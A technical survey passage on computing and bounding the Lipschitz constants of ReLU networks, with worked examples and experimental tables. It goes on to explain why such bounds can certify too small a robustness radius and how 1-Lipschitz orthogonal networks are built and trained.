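The solver needs the limits l and u for every unit before it starts, so the input region must be bounded. LipMIP gets these limits from FastLip's interval computation. Overly wide limits slow the search but do not change the answer. A unit needs no on/off variable if its limits show that it cannot switch within the region, which is why small balls are easier than large ones.

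For ℓ∞ perturbations, the objective is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. Since |g| = ReLU(g) + ReLU(−g), the same three operations can express it. For ℓ1 perturbations, the objective is the gradient's largest absolute entry, which they can express using max(s, t) = s + ReLU(t − s). The ℓ2 norm involves squares, so it does not fit into a linear program. The formulation also covers networks with several outputs if the output norm is ℓ1, ℓ∞ or the cross-norm.

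### Stopping the solver early

A solver first lets every on/off variable take any value from 0 to 1. The resulting linear program is quick to solve, and its maximum is never below the true constant because allowing the in-between values only adds candidates. The solver then splits the problem into two cases, one with a chosen variable fixed to 0 and one with it fixed to 1, bounds each case separately, and repeats the process with other variables.

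The earlier example f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1), with true constant 1 and formal constant 2, shows the steps. For x between −3 and 3, both units receive values from −4 to 2, and the derivative is a1 + a2. The linear program gives a bound of 1.5, attained for example at x = 0 and a1 = a2 = ¾. Fixing a1 to 0 lowers the bound to 1. Fixing a1 to 1 requires x ≥ 1, which limits a2 to at most ½ and leaves the bound at 1.5. The solver then splits this second case on a2. Setting a2 to 1 would require x ≤ −1, so the two units cannot both be on, and setting a2 to 0 gives a derivative of 1. The maximum is therefore 1.

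Every input belongs to one of the cases, so at any point in the search the largest bound among the remaining cases is valid for the whole region. Stopping after one split would give 1.5, which is too large but still a valid upper bound.

In Jordan and Dimakis's tests on random networks with 16 inputs and two hidden layers of 16 units, stopping the exact computation early saved much time only when it left a large error. The full computation took 363 seconds on average. The linear program alone took 0.02 seconds but overestimated the constant by 462%. The solver took 133 seconds to bring its upper bound to at most twice the best gradient norm it had found, which left an error of 92%. Reducing the error to 9% took 356 seconds.

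Jordan and Dimakis also tried a version of the cross-norm on networks with 100 classes. One program for all rival classes took 6 seconds and returned a constant of 350, while separate programs for each rival took 98 seconds and returned 72. They attribute the difference to the cross-norm, but their formula for the separate programs takes the smallest of the margin constants, and a constant that covers all rivals must be at least as large as the largest. A third program, which searched over all the score differences directly, also returned 350, so the cross-norm's constant seems to be no larger than the largest margin constant.

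### Branch and bound over activation patterns

*LipBaB*, by Bhowmick and colleagues, searches the input region and keeps a list of convex pieces of it. For each piece, it marks every unit as on, off or undecided and, like FastLip, computes an interval for each Jacobian entry. It then forms a matrix from the largest absolute value in each interval, and the operator norm of this matrix is an upper bound on the piece's Lipschitz constant.

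At each step, the algorithm takes the piece with the largest upper bound and picks an undecided unit in the earliest layer that has one. All earlier layers are linear on this piece, so the unit's input is a linear function of x, and the hyperplane where it is zero cuts the piece in two. A linear program checks that each half is non-empty. The algorithm then finds any other units that the cut has decided and computes new bounds. When the piece with the largest bound has no undecided units left, its bound is the norm of an actual Jacobian and no other piece can exceed it, so this bound is the exact constant.

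For the function f above, the first bound is 2. Cutting at x = 1 leaves a piece with x > 1, where the second unit is off and the derivative is 1, and a piece with x < 1, where the first unit is off and the derivative is at most 1. This single cut therefore lowers the bound to 1, the exact Lipschitz constant of f.

If the region contains p linear pieces, the search creates at most 2p − 1 subproblems, and usually far fewer. Here too, stopping early gives a valid upper bound. LipBaB works for every ℓp norm, including ℓ2, because it uses the norm only when evaluating a finished matrix. To compute the global constant, it starts with every unit undecided and no limits on the input.

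The largest network that Bhowmick and colleagues tested had 10 inputs, three hidden layers of 30 units and 3 outputs. On the box with all inputs between 0 and 0.1, the first interval bound for the ℓ∞ norm was 272. The search lowered it to 63 in 19 seconds and reached the exact value, 39.1, after 60 seconds. Exactness depends on the linear programming solver. Because the solver works with a small tolerance, it may in rare cases accept an empty piece, and the reported constant could then be too large.

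*ExLipBaB*, by Splittgerber, extends the search to different ℓp norms for inputs and outputs and to other piecewise linear activations, such as leaky ReLU, learned splines, max-pooling and GroupSort, which sorts the units of a layer within small groups. It cuts a piece into one part for each linear form the activation can take, rather than just into "on" and "off". For a group of k sorted units, there is one part for each of the k! possible orders.

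On one ReLU network, discarding pieces whose bounds were below the sampled lower bound greatly reduced the number of stored pieces but not the number of steps. The search always works on the piece with the largest bound, so it would never have reached the discarded ones.

Splittgerber trained small networks on three tabular datasets and computed their global ℓ2 constants. MaxMin in the table is GroupSort with groups of two.

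| Dataset | Layer sizes | Activation | Exact constant | Time | Layer product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 9-16-16-1 | ReLU | 11.21 | 21 seconds | 14.27 |
| Abalone | 9-16-16-1 | MaxMin | 4.49 | 6 minutes | 10.41 |
| Wine quality | 11-12-12-1 | ReLU | 1.74 | 37 seconds | 5.86 |
| Wine quality | 11-12-12-1 | MaxMin | 2.79 | 2 seconds | 3.78 |
| Wine quality | 11-24-24-1 | MaxMin | 4.23 | 6 minutes | 6.10 |
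| Bike sharing | 13-20-16-8-3 | ReLU | 10,802 | 11 hours | 30,848 |

The computation for the 11-24-24-1 network with ReLU had not finished after 12 hours, and the one for the bike-sharing network with MaxMin had not finished after 24 hours. The number of units is thus a poor guide to the running time, which also depends on the size of the input region. For the 11-24-24-1 network with MaxMin, restricting each input to between −0.1 and 0.1 cut the time from 6 minutes to 5 seconds and lowered the constant from 4.23 to 3.32.

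### How far the bounds overshoot

Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP to measure the errors of faster methods under ℓ∞ perturbations. They trained 20 networks with layer sizes 784-20-20-20-2 to distinguish the MNIST digits 1 and 7, and computed local constants on 20 randomly centred ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.1 for each network. They also trained 20 networks on synthetic data with 10 inputs and computed the constant over the unit cube, where every input ranges from 0 to 1. The paper gives the layer sizes of these synthetic-data networks as 10-20-30-20-2 in one place and 10-20-30-30-2 in another. LipMIP took 69 seconds on average for the MNIST networks and 39 for the synthetic ones.

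| Upper bound | Average overestimate, MNIST | Average overestimate, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| LipMIP's linear program | 39% | 362% |
| FastLip | 63% | 388% |
| LipSDP, converted from ℓ2 | 114% | 39% |
| Layer product, converted from ℓ2 | 213% | 997% |

For a given margin, a constant that is 63% too large yields 61% of the radius that the exact constant would certify, and one that is 997% too large yields 9%, unless the size of the ball caps the radius.

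FastLip gives a tighter bound than LipSDP on MNIST but a much looser one on the synthetic data. FastLip's bound is local, and in a ball of radius 0.1 few slopes are uncertain. The unit cube is an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5, in which more units can switch, and the intervals for the Jacobian entries widen from layer to layer. LipSDP bounds the global ℓ2 constant, so its bound does not tighten in a smaller ball. It treats the units jointly, which avoids much of the loss from intervals. However, converting its result to ℓ∞ multiplies it by 28 for MNIST and by only 3.2 for the ten inputs of the synthetic data. The two experiments differ in region, dimension and training data, so they do not show how much each difference contributes.

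The LipSDP errors of 114% and 39% may be lower than a valid version of LipSDP would have produced, because Jordan and Dimakis used the variant that couples different units. Splittgerber's exact constants show that this variant's estimate can fall below the true value in practice. It returned 1.30 for the smaller wine-quality ReLU network, whose constant is 1.74, and 5,895 for the bike-sharing network, whose constant is 10,802. The version with one multiplier per unit, which is valid, gave 1.84 on the wine-quality network.

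For ℓ1 perturbations, by contrast, the reported LipSDP errors are too high. Jordan and Dimakis report that on the MNIST networks at radius 0.1, LipSDP overestimates the Lipschitz constant by 16,147% and FastLip by 43%. They multiplied LipSDP's ℓ2 bound by 28 here too, but no factor is needed because a perturbation's ℓ2 length never exceeds its ℓ1 length. Without the factor, LipSDP's overestimate is about 480%. On random networks with 16 inputs, removing the factor of 4 lowers LipSDP's error from 560% to 65%, below FastLip's 168%.

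### What training does to the constant

To track the constant during training, Jordan and Dimakis used networks with two inputs and hidden layers of 20, 40 and 20 units. They trained on 256 synthetic points for 1,000 epochs and ran LipMIP over the unit square every 25 epochs. The true constant rose during training, and the gap between it and the faster estimates widened. An estimate that is fairly accurate for a network with random weights can therefore be poor for the same network after training.

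Weight decay, which adds a penalty on large weights to the training objective, did not reliably lower the true Lipschitz constant. The constant was higher with a penalty on the squared weights than with no penalty. This can happen because smaller weights tend to lower the layer product, but the true constant also depends on how the layers line up and which activation patterns occur. Researchers who tracked only the layer product could have mistaken its decline for a smoother network.

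Adversarial training lowered the Lipschitz constant more than any other method tested. It replaced every training point with a copy moved a fixed step in the direction given by the signs of the gradient, to increase the network's error. These comparisons used one dataset and one architecture, with penalties chosen to avoid reducing training accuracy, so they are weak evidence about weight decay or adversarial training in general.

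Changing the architecture affected the estimates more than the true Lipschitz constant. In another set of two-input networks, the true constant rose only slightly as the hidden layers became wider, while the absolute errors of the fast methods kept growing. The estimates grew exponentially with depth.

### From tiny networks to larger ones

Jordan and Dimakis hoped that errors measured on small networks could be extrapolated to larger ones. Later comparisons suggest that the percentages cannot. Shi and colleagues computed local ℓ∞ constants around a single 16-dimensional input for networks of increasing width, and stopped LipMIP after 1,000 seconds and LipBaB after about 60:

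| Method | 32 units per hidden layer | 64 units | 128 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP | 12.13 (exact) | 102.64 (stopped) | 456.89 (stopped) |
| LipBaB | 12.13 (exact) | 30.59 (stopped) | 73.71 (stopped) |
| Linear bounds, no branching | 12.28 | 17.45 | 35.66 |
| RecurJac | 12.38 | 20.25 | 47.23 |
| LipSDP, converted from ℓ2 | 21.49 | 27.27 | no result |
| Layer product | 24.31 | 33.02 | 49.39 |

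On the smallest network, RecurJac, the successor of FastLip, overestimated the Lipschitz constant by only 2%, compared with the 63% and 388% that Jordan and Dimakis measured for FastLip. At twice the width, LipMIP was stopped after 1,000 seconds with a bound three times the layer product. On a three-layer MNIST network, its bound after two minutes was 14,219, while the layer product was 3,257. Stopping LipMIP early still gives a valid bound, but it can be looser than the layer product, so it is worth computing both and using the smaller.

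When exact methods can't handle a network, the ratio of a loose upper bound to a tighter one gives a minimum for the loose bound's error. On the six-layer CIFAR-10 network of Shi and colleagues, the layer product was 348 times their linear bound, so it was at least 348 times the true constant. On their six-layer TinyImageNet network, the factor was at least 3,400. In Jordan and Dimakis's experiments, the layer product was only 3 and 11 times the true constant.

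Depth alone can produce such factors. Xu and Sivaranjani computed ℓ2 bounds for random networks with 10 units per layer. With 5 layers, the layer product was 21.0, and LipSDP with one multiplier per unit gave 4.9. With 25 layers, the layer product was 564,727 and LipSDP gave 26.2. Since LipSDP also gives an upper bound, the layer product was more than 21,000 times the true constant.

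## Why a correct Lipschitz bound can certify far too little

Even an exact Lipschitz constant can give a certified radius much smaller than the true distance to a change of class. The certified radius is the margin divided by the constant. This is the distance at which the margin would reach zero if it fell all the way at the steepest rate found anywhere in the region, but most margins fall more slowly.

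Take a network with one input whose margin is

g(x) = 1 − 10·ReLU(x − 0.9),

and start at x = 0. The margin stays at 1 until x = 0.9, then drops with slope −10 and reaches zero at x = 1, so the true distance is 1. The global constant is 10, which certifies a radius of only 0.1. Local constants do better. On balls of radius up to 0.9 the margin is flat and its constant is 0, so a ball of radius 0.9 certifies 0.9. Any larger ball includes part of the steep section, and the certificate falls back to 0.1.

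All of these constants are exact. Luo and colleagues write that exact local constants yield exact certified radii, but the best one here yields 0.9 instead of 1. A better formula for combining the margin with the constant would not help. Zhang and colleagues show that for any margin and any constant, some function with those values reaches a tie at exactly the certified radius. Certifying a larger radius requires more information about the network.

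### Adding up local constants

One source of further information is how the local constant grows with the size of the ball. Let L(t) be the margin constant over the ball of radius t around x, and move from x to x + δ in a straight line of length r. After a distance t, the path is still inside the ball of radius t, so the margin is falling at a rate of at most L(t). Integrating over the whole path gives

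g(x) − g(x + δ) ≤ ∫₀ʳ L(t) dt.

The predicted class therefore cannot change while this integral is less than g(x). In the example, L(t) is 0 up to t = 0.9 and 10 after that, so for r ≥ 0.9 the integral is 10·(r − 0.9). This reaches 1 at r = 1, so the integrated certificate gives the true distance.

Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018) prove this bound in *RecurJac* and use it for certification. They divide the radius into 30 equal intervals and multiply the length of each by the local constant at its outer end, where it is largest. For an adversarially trained four-layer MNIST network, the average certified ℓ∞ radius against the runner-up class was 0.074, compared with 0.042 for FastLip. With three layers, it was 0.116, compared with 0.096. RecurJac's constants are also tighter than FastLip's, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the integral.

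Integration can at most double the certified radius, provided that the single-ball certificate already uses the best ball. Let R be the largest radius that any single ball certifies. For every t > R, L(t) must be at least g(x)/R, because otherwise the ball of radius t would certify more than R. Beyond R, the integral therefore grows at a rate of at least g(x)/R, and it reaches g(x) by r = 2R. The margin 1 − ReLU(x − 1) attains this factor of two at x = 0, where a single ball certifies a radius of 1 and the integral certifies 2.

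This requires computing many local constants per image. On a ten-layer CIFAR-10 network, RecurJac took 10.5 seconds on one processor core to compute one constant, so 30 would take over five minutes.

### Steep points off the path

L(t) still covers the whole ball, including points far from the path to the nearest tie. Treating each direction separately helps only if, for each direction, one also restricts the points to the ray that leaves x in that direction. To see why, suppose the points still range over the whole ball. For a direction v of length 1, let Lv be the margin's largest rate of change along v at any point of the ball. A perturbation along v is then safe up to g(x)/Lv, or up to the edge of the ball if that is nearer. A certificate has to hold in every direction, so it is limited by the smallest of these radii, which belongs to the largest Lv. The largest Lv is a maximum over directions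 of a maximum over points, and taking the two maxima in the other order gives the same number, which is the ordinary Lipschitz constant.

The worked network shows the difference at the input (1, 3) under ℓ2 perturbations, where the scores are 4 and 0 and the margin is therefore 4. The nearest tie is at (−1, 1), which is 2√2 ≈ 2.83 away. Along the straight path to it, the margin's gradient is (1, 1), with length √2. But every ball of radius greater than √2 around (1, 3) also contains points with x1 > |x2|, where the gradient is (0, 2), with length 2. A single constant, global or local, therefore certifies a radius of 4/2 = 2. Integrating the local constant over the radius gives √2 · √2 + 2·(r − √2), which reaches 4 at r ≈ 2.41, still short of 2.83.

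Computing a separate bound for each direction doesn't change this. In the downward direction, the largest rate of change anywhere in the ball is 2, so a margin of 4 gives a certified radius of 2. Along the downward ray, however, the margin falls at rate 1 for the first two units and at rate 2 for the third, so it reaches zero only at a distance of 3.

The slack can even be infinite, because a Lipschitz constant bounds the margin's rate of change in either direction. The margin 1 + 10·ReLU(x) never drops below 1, so the predicted class never changes, but the global, local and integrated certificates at x = 0 are all 0.1.

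Corners in the decision boundary, the set of inputs where two classes tie, cause a further loss. Consider the margin

g(x) = max(x1, …, xn),

which is positive unless every coordinate is zero or negative. Its ℓ2 constant is 1 on every ball, so at the input (1, 1, …, 1) all three certificates give a radius of 1. The nearest tie is at the origin, √n away. For the 3,072 inputs of CIFAR-10, the true distance would be 55 times the certified radius.

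*Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) traces this loss to the flat pieces of ReLU networks. With a global constant L, an input just qualifies for a certificate of radius ε when its margin is εL. In a ReLU network, these inputs form a surface made of flat pieces. The inputs at ℓ2 distance ε from a corner form a rounded surface, so the two surfaces cannot coincide. In the example above, no input with all coordinates between 0 and ε qualifies, but only those within ε of the origin are vulnerable. By Leino's formula, the vulnerable inputs fill 79% of this cube in two dimensions and 0.25% in ten. This thought experiment considers one sharp corner and doesn't measure how common such corners are in trained networks.

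Leino also proves that, for any decision boundary a Lipschitz function can produce, some Lipschitz function with the same boundary has an exact certificate everywhere. In the example, one can replace the positive part of the margin with the square root of ReLU(x1)² + … + ReLU(xn)². This function is positive at the same inputs and also has constant 1, but its value at (1, 1, …, 1) is √n, the true distance. A ReLU network can only approximate this curved function, and a close approximation takes additional units.

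### Bounding the margin instead of its slope

Many verifiers compute a lower bound on the margin over the ball of radius ε without using slopes, and certify the prediction if the bound is positive. For g(x) = 1 − 10·ReLU(x − 0.9) and ε = 0.95, the ReLU's input is at most 0.05, so the margin is at least 0.5. The same calculation succeeds at every radius below 1. The Lipschitz constant on the ball of radius 0.95 is already 10, because it depends on whether the ReLU's input can exceed zero, not on how far.

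Finding the exact minimum of the margin is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so verifiers often relax the problem, and the relaxation adds its own error. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, use the fact that z = ReLU(y) is equivalent to three conditions:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z·(z − y) = 0.

They then replace the products of numbers with inner products of vectors, which gives a semidefinite program. Unlike their earlier bound on the gradient, this program bounds the scores themselves and handles any number of layers.

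Their illustration has the same two hidden units as the worked network. For inputs between −1 and 1, the largest value of F1 + F2 is 2. A linear program that relaxes each ReLU separately gives 3, because at (1, 0) it allows both units to output 1.5. The semidefinite program gives 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41. F1 + F2 is 0 at the origin and its exact Lipschitz constant for ℓ∞ perturbations is 2, so the Lipschitz bound equals the true maximum. So bounding the scores directly is not always tighter than bounding their slopes.

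Raghunathan and colleagues ran both kinds of certificate on the same MNIST networks, using 1,000 test images and ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.1. The first two networks have one hidden layer of 500 units, and the third has three hidden layers. The table gives certified accuracy, with the accuracy under a standard attack in the last row as an upper limit:

| Method | Trained to minimise the gradient bound | Trained to minimise the linear program's bound | Adversarially trained |
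|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient bound (Lipschitz) | 65% | 7% | not applicable |
| Linear program | 3% | 78% | 0% |
| Semidefinite program | 80% | 80% | 82% |
| Accuracy under attack | 85% | 82% | 91% |

On the network trained for the gradient bound, the semidefinite program certified 15 percentage points more than that bound did. Path slack explains only part of this gap. The gradient bound also overestimates the local constants because it is global and comes from a relaxation.

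The linear program did far worse than the gradient bound on the first network and far better on the second. Its error comes from hidden units that can switch on or off within the ball. Raghunathan and colleagues found that, for a typical image, 75% of the hidden units in the first network could switch, compared with 20% in the second. Each of the two methods was useful only on the network trained for it, while the semidefinite program worked on all three networks.

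### One constant for every input

The semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, and the linear program took about 5. At that speed, certifying the 10,000 test images of MNIST would take about 174 days with the semidefinite program and 35 with the linear one. The gradient bound needs 45 semidefinite programs in total, one per pair of digits.

After that, each image needs only a forward pass and one comparison per rival class. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes this comparison, which is between the margin and the margin constant times ε. A deployed classifier can therefore attach a certificate to each prediction as it makes it. Complete verification settles every case, but Brau and colleagues consider it too slow for this on networks of interesting size.

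A bound that takes little compute is also practical to use in training. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) explains that Lipschitz certificates can be loose because the bound on the constant may be poor and because the constant describes only the worst local behaviour. It argues that training can reduce both problems by controlling the constant and including the certificate in the objective. In the table above, the gradient bound certified 65% of images on the network trained for it and 7% on the other network.

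### The objection of Huster, Chiang and Chadha

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, argue that training against a Lipschitz bound has a built-in limit. The argument runs as follows:

1. Robust functions with small constants exist. If images of different classes are always more than c apart, some function with constant 2/c classifies them all correctly and keeps each prediction stable within c/2. In ℓ∞, 95% of MNIST images are at least 0.98 from the nearest image of another class, and 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 0.39 away. This would allow radii of about 0.49 and 0.2, far above what any method could certify at the time. (The function may still do badly on new images.)
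2. In practice, developers usually bound the constant by the product of the layer norms and penalise this product during training. The relevant networks are therefore those whose product is at most some number k.
3. With ReLU units and ℓ∞ norms throughout, the slope of such a network can vary only a limited amount along any line through the input space. Let V be the total of all changes in slope along the line, plus the absolute slopes at its two far ends. Then V is at most 2k. The inputs to the first layer have constant slopes of at most 1, so for each of them V is at most 2. A layer's weighted sums multiply the largest V by at most the layer's ℓ∞ norm, and a ReLU never increases V.
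4. Some functions with a small Lipschitz constant have a large V. The slope of |x| changes from −1 to 1, so V = 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 and the layer product must be at least 2, although the constant is 1. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and nine kinks has V = 20 and needs a product of at least 10.
5. A penalty on the layer product therefore conflicts with accuracy whenever the task requires scores that rise and fall repeatedly.

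In the MNIST experiments, strengthening the penalty enlarged the certified radii at first, but beyond some point it only reduced accuracy on both training and test images. Adding layers helped little. These results suggest that the networks could not fit the data under the penalty, as the argument predicts.

The limit applies to one way of bounding the Lipschitz constant, as Huster and colleagues also conclude. They show that the earlier semidefinite bound of Raghunathan and others, which treats two layers together, allows functions that no layer product of the same size allows. The quantity it bounds, the formal constant, is exactly 1 for |x| but is still loose for functions with many kinks.

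They also claim that the limit carries over to ℓ2 because the ℓ2 norm of a matrix never exceeds its ℓ∞ norm. That is false, since the matrix with the single column (1, 1) has ℓ2 norm √2 and ℓ∞ norm 1. Even if the inequality were true, it would not support their claim, because the networks with a small ℓ2 product would then include all those with a small ℓ∞ product and possibly others to which the limit does not apply. Brau and colleagues do cite a related result, that ReLU layers with constrained norms cannot represent |x| while preserving the length of the gradient.

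Other activations avoid the limit. A network can compute |x| by mapping x to the pair (x, −x), sorting the pair in descending order and returning the first entry. Both weight matrices have ℓ∞ norm 1 and sorting never increases ℓ∞ distances, so the product bound is 1. According to Brau and colleagues, networks that sort their units in groups can approximate every Lipschitz function with one output under ℓ∞ without exceeding its constant. They also cite a 2025 proof that ReLU networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, can do the same. It is unknown whether either result extends to several outputs.

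### Changing the network

*Linearity grafting*, introduced in 2022, makes a network easier to verify by replacing some of its ReLUs with linear functions whose slopes and offsets are learned in further training. A linear unit cannot switch between active and inactive, so a verifier handles it without relaxation error. *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (Han and Kim, 2025) uses the technique to tighten local Lipschitz constants by replacing units whose inputs can vary widely within the ball and whose weights into the next layer are large.

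They report these results for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to two brightness levels:

| Training | Local ℓ∞ constant | Accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 65.95 | 80.1% | 36.7% |
| Certified, with interval bounds | 20.82 | 61.5% | 49.5% |
| Adversarial, with grafting | 16.63 | 71.1% | 52.0% |

Two newer certified training methods reached verified accuracies of 57.0% and 58.3% with about the same ordinary accuracy, but took nearly five times as long to train as a basic version of grafting. The choice of which units to graft can make a large difference. On a CIFAR-10 network with 17 million parameters, the selection rule of the original 2022 method gave a verified accuracy of 9.4%, compared with 32.3% for Han and Kim's rule. On the small network, choosing units by their average sensitivity instead of their maximum sensitivity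 raised the constant from 16.63 to 23.60. However, grafting the units that Han and Kim's rule scores lowest instead of highest changed little, giving a constant of 17.49 and a verified accuracy of 51.7%.

The verified accuracies do not depend on the reported constants, because they come from αβ-CROWN, a verifier that bounds the margin directly. The constants themselves need some caution because Han and Kim's proofs compute the local constant as the width of the output range divided by 2ε, which can be far smaller than the steepest slope. For g(x) = 1 − 10·ReLU(x − 0.9) on the interval from −1 to 1, this ratio is 0.5, but the true constant is 10. Their lemma that grafting never raises the constant is also false for the true constant. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0, but replacing its first unit with x/2 gives slopes of ½ and −½.

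Easier verification also came with lower robustness to attacks. On a larger network, grafting raised verified accuracy from 1.5% to 46.2%, but lowered accuracy under attack from 74.0% to 58.3% and ordinary accuracy from 86.8% to 74.3%. The gap between verified accuracy and accuracy under attack narrowed by about 60 percentage points, and about a quarter of that came from the fall in accuracy under attack.

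A small certificate may be due to a fragile network rather than an overly cautious method. Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary image classifier, a ResNet-56, with a network built to have ℓ2 constant 1, at the same CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, which falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. That is an average drop of about 146 per unit of distance, and no valid certificate for the ResNet-56 at this image can exceed about 0.07. The other network has a certified radius of about 0.24, which implies a margin of about 0.34 by the formula for ℓ2 certificates. This margin is a thirtieth of the ResNet-56's, yet the certified radius is more than three times the distance at which the ResNet-56 changes its prediction.

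## Networks built to have a known Lipschitz constant

The 1-Lipschitz network in this comparison needs no algorithm to bound its Lipschitz constant, because its design guarantees a bound of 1. If every layer has ℓ2 operator norm at most 1 and the activations never increase distances, the product of the layer norms is at most 1, whatever values the weights take during training. The certified ℓ2 radius is then the margin divided by √2.

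The layer product is loose in ordinary networks because successive layers magnify different directions most. Orthogonal matrices avoid this. A square matrix Q is orthogonal if QᵀQ = I, the identity matrix, and then Qv has the same ℓ2 length as v for every v. No direction gets preferential treatment, so it doesn't matter whether the worst directions of different layers line up, and a chain of orthogonal matrices has norm exactly 1. (A layer with fewer outputs than inputs has to flatten some directions, but Luo and colleagues show that its norm can still be 1.)

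### Building an orthogonal layer

A training step changes the weights slightly and usually makes an orthogonal matrix non-orthogonal. One remedy is to penalise the size of WᵀW − I, but this only keeps W close to orthogonal, so the constant is no longer strictly 1. Most methods instead let training adjust an unconstrained matrix θ and compute the weights from θ with a formula that always returns an orthogonal matrix. The Cayley transform is one such formula:

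1. Let A = θ − θᵀ. This matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A, and it follows that v · Av = 0 for every v.
2. The matrix I − A is invertible. If it sent some v to zero, then v = Av, so v · v = v · Av = 0 and v is itself zero.
3. Let Q = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A). Transposing reverses the sign of A, so Qᵀ = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.
4. Then QᵀQ = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹(I − A)⁻¹(I + A). All four factors come from A alone, so their order doesn't matter, and they cancel to I.

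In two dimensions, A has rows (0, −a) and (a, 0), and Q is a rotation by twice the arctangent of a. For a = ½, Q has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). No finite a gives a rotation by 180 degrees. More generally, as Luo and colleagues note, the transform cannot produce any orthogonal matrix with eigenvalue −1, including all reflections.

The matrix exponential I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … is another option. For the same A it gives a rotation by a radians, so it reaches 180 degrees at a = π. But a program has to cut the series off, and with a = ½, stopping after A²/2 gives a matrix of norm 1.008, slightly too large for a 1-Lipschitz layer.

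In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) avoid the series by using the formula I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, where V is an unconstrained matrix with few columns. The resulting matrix reverses every direction spanned by the columns of V and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged. Computing it requires inverting only a small matrix. The formula produces only symmetric orthogonal matrices, but in their experiments deep networks built from such layers did as well as those with more general ones.

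Image networks mostly use convolutions, which apply the same small array of weights, the kernel, at every position. Orthogonalising the kernel does not make the whole convolution orthogonal. The usual solution is to use the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves and preserves ℓ2 lengths. If the kernel wraps around the edges of the image, the transform turns a convolution on c channels into a separate c × c matrix for each wave frequency. The convolution is 1-Lipschitz exactly when all these matrices have norm at most 1, so one can apply the complex version of the Cayley transform or the block reflector to each matrix and then transform back. This adds two Fourier transforms per layer to every evaluation.

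*LipNeXt* uses no learned convolutions. It proves that, when the kernel is small compared with the image, a single-channel convolution preserves ℓ2 lengths only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. The layers of LipNeXt therefore shift some channels by one pixel and mix channels with orthogonal matrices. Training updates these matrices directly, multiplying each by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix at every step. Because the steps are small, the exponential can be approximated with a short series. Once per epoch, the method replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove accumulated errors.

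Such layers are easy to implement incorrectly. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet et al., 2026) presents a library of 1-Lipschitz layers whose tests uncovered critical errors in existing implementations.

### Activations that keep the gradient's length

Orthogonal layers are linear, so the network also needs activations, but ReLU is poorly suited because it can shrink gradients. Dividing the matrix W of the worked network by √2 makes it orthogonal. At the input (−1, 3), ReLU switches off the second unit, so moving along (1, −1) no longer changes any output, and the part of the gradient that would have passed through that unit is lost. If the inactive units carry half of the gradient's squared length at each of ten layers, the gradient shrinks by a factor of √2 per layer and 32 overall. The bound of 1 is still valid, but the scores change so slowly with the input that the margins and certified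 radii stay small.

Brau and colleagues point out that if a smooth two-class margin has a gradient of ℓ2 length exactly 1 around the decision boundary, the margin equals the distance to the boundary there, so the certificate is exact.

GroupSort preserves the gradient's length because sorting only rearranges numbers, so its Jacobian is a permutation matrix away from ties. For ℓ2, absolute values work as well as MaxMin, which sorts in pairs, because orthogonal matrices and an absolute value can reproduce MaxMin. An orthogonal matrix can turn the pair (x, y) into (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. Taking the absolute value of the second number and applying the same matrix again gives the larger and the smaller of x and y. LipNeXt therefore applies absolute values to some of its channels and leaves the others unchanged.

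ReLU itself works better with a residual connection. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, propose the layer

x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b),

where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W. Its Jacobian is I − (2/‖W‖²) · WᵀΛW, where Λ again records which units are on. The eigenvalues of WᵀΛW lie between 0 and ‖W‖², so those of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1. Since the Jacobian is symmetric, its norm is at most 1.

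With one input, W = 1 and b = 0, this layer computes x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at the kink. A plain chain of 1-Lipschitz ReLU layers cannot compute this function. The example makes it less surprising that residual ReLU networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a bounded closed domain while staying 1-Lipschitz themselves, as Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved in 2025. Their theorem does not guarantee that training will find the approximation.

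### Training for large margins

A 1-Lipschitz network can still have margins close to zero, so training has to enlarge them. Let the margin M be the score of the true class minus the highest other score. The hinge loss max(0, √2·ε − M) is zero when the network classifies the image correctly with a certified radius of at least ε.

A smoother alternative subtracts an offset m from the true class's score, divides all scores by a temperature t, and applies cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. After multiplication by t, the loss for two classes is

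t · ln(1 + exp((m − M)/t)).

As t shrinks to 0, this loss becomes the hinge loss with m in place of √2·ε. With a larger t, the loss keeps decreasing as the margin grows well beyond m. According to Brau and colleagues, a larger t raises certified accuracy at large radii and lowers ordinary accuracy.

*LiST* (2026) presents the offset and temperature as remedies for networks whose constant is fixed at 1, a restriction that can prevent large margins, according to the paper. But the certificate does not depend on the absolute size of the margin, because multiplying all scores by 10 multiplies both the margin and the constant by 10 and leaves the radius unchanged. The scaling does change how strongly cross-entropy reacts to each image, which the temperature controls.

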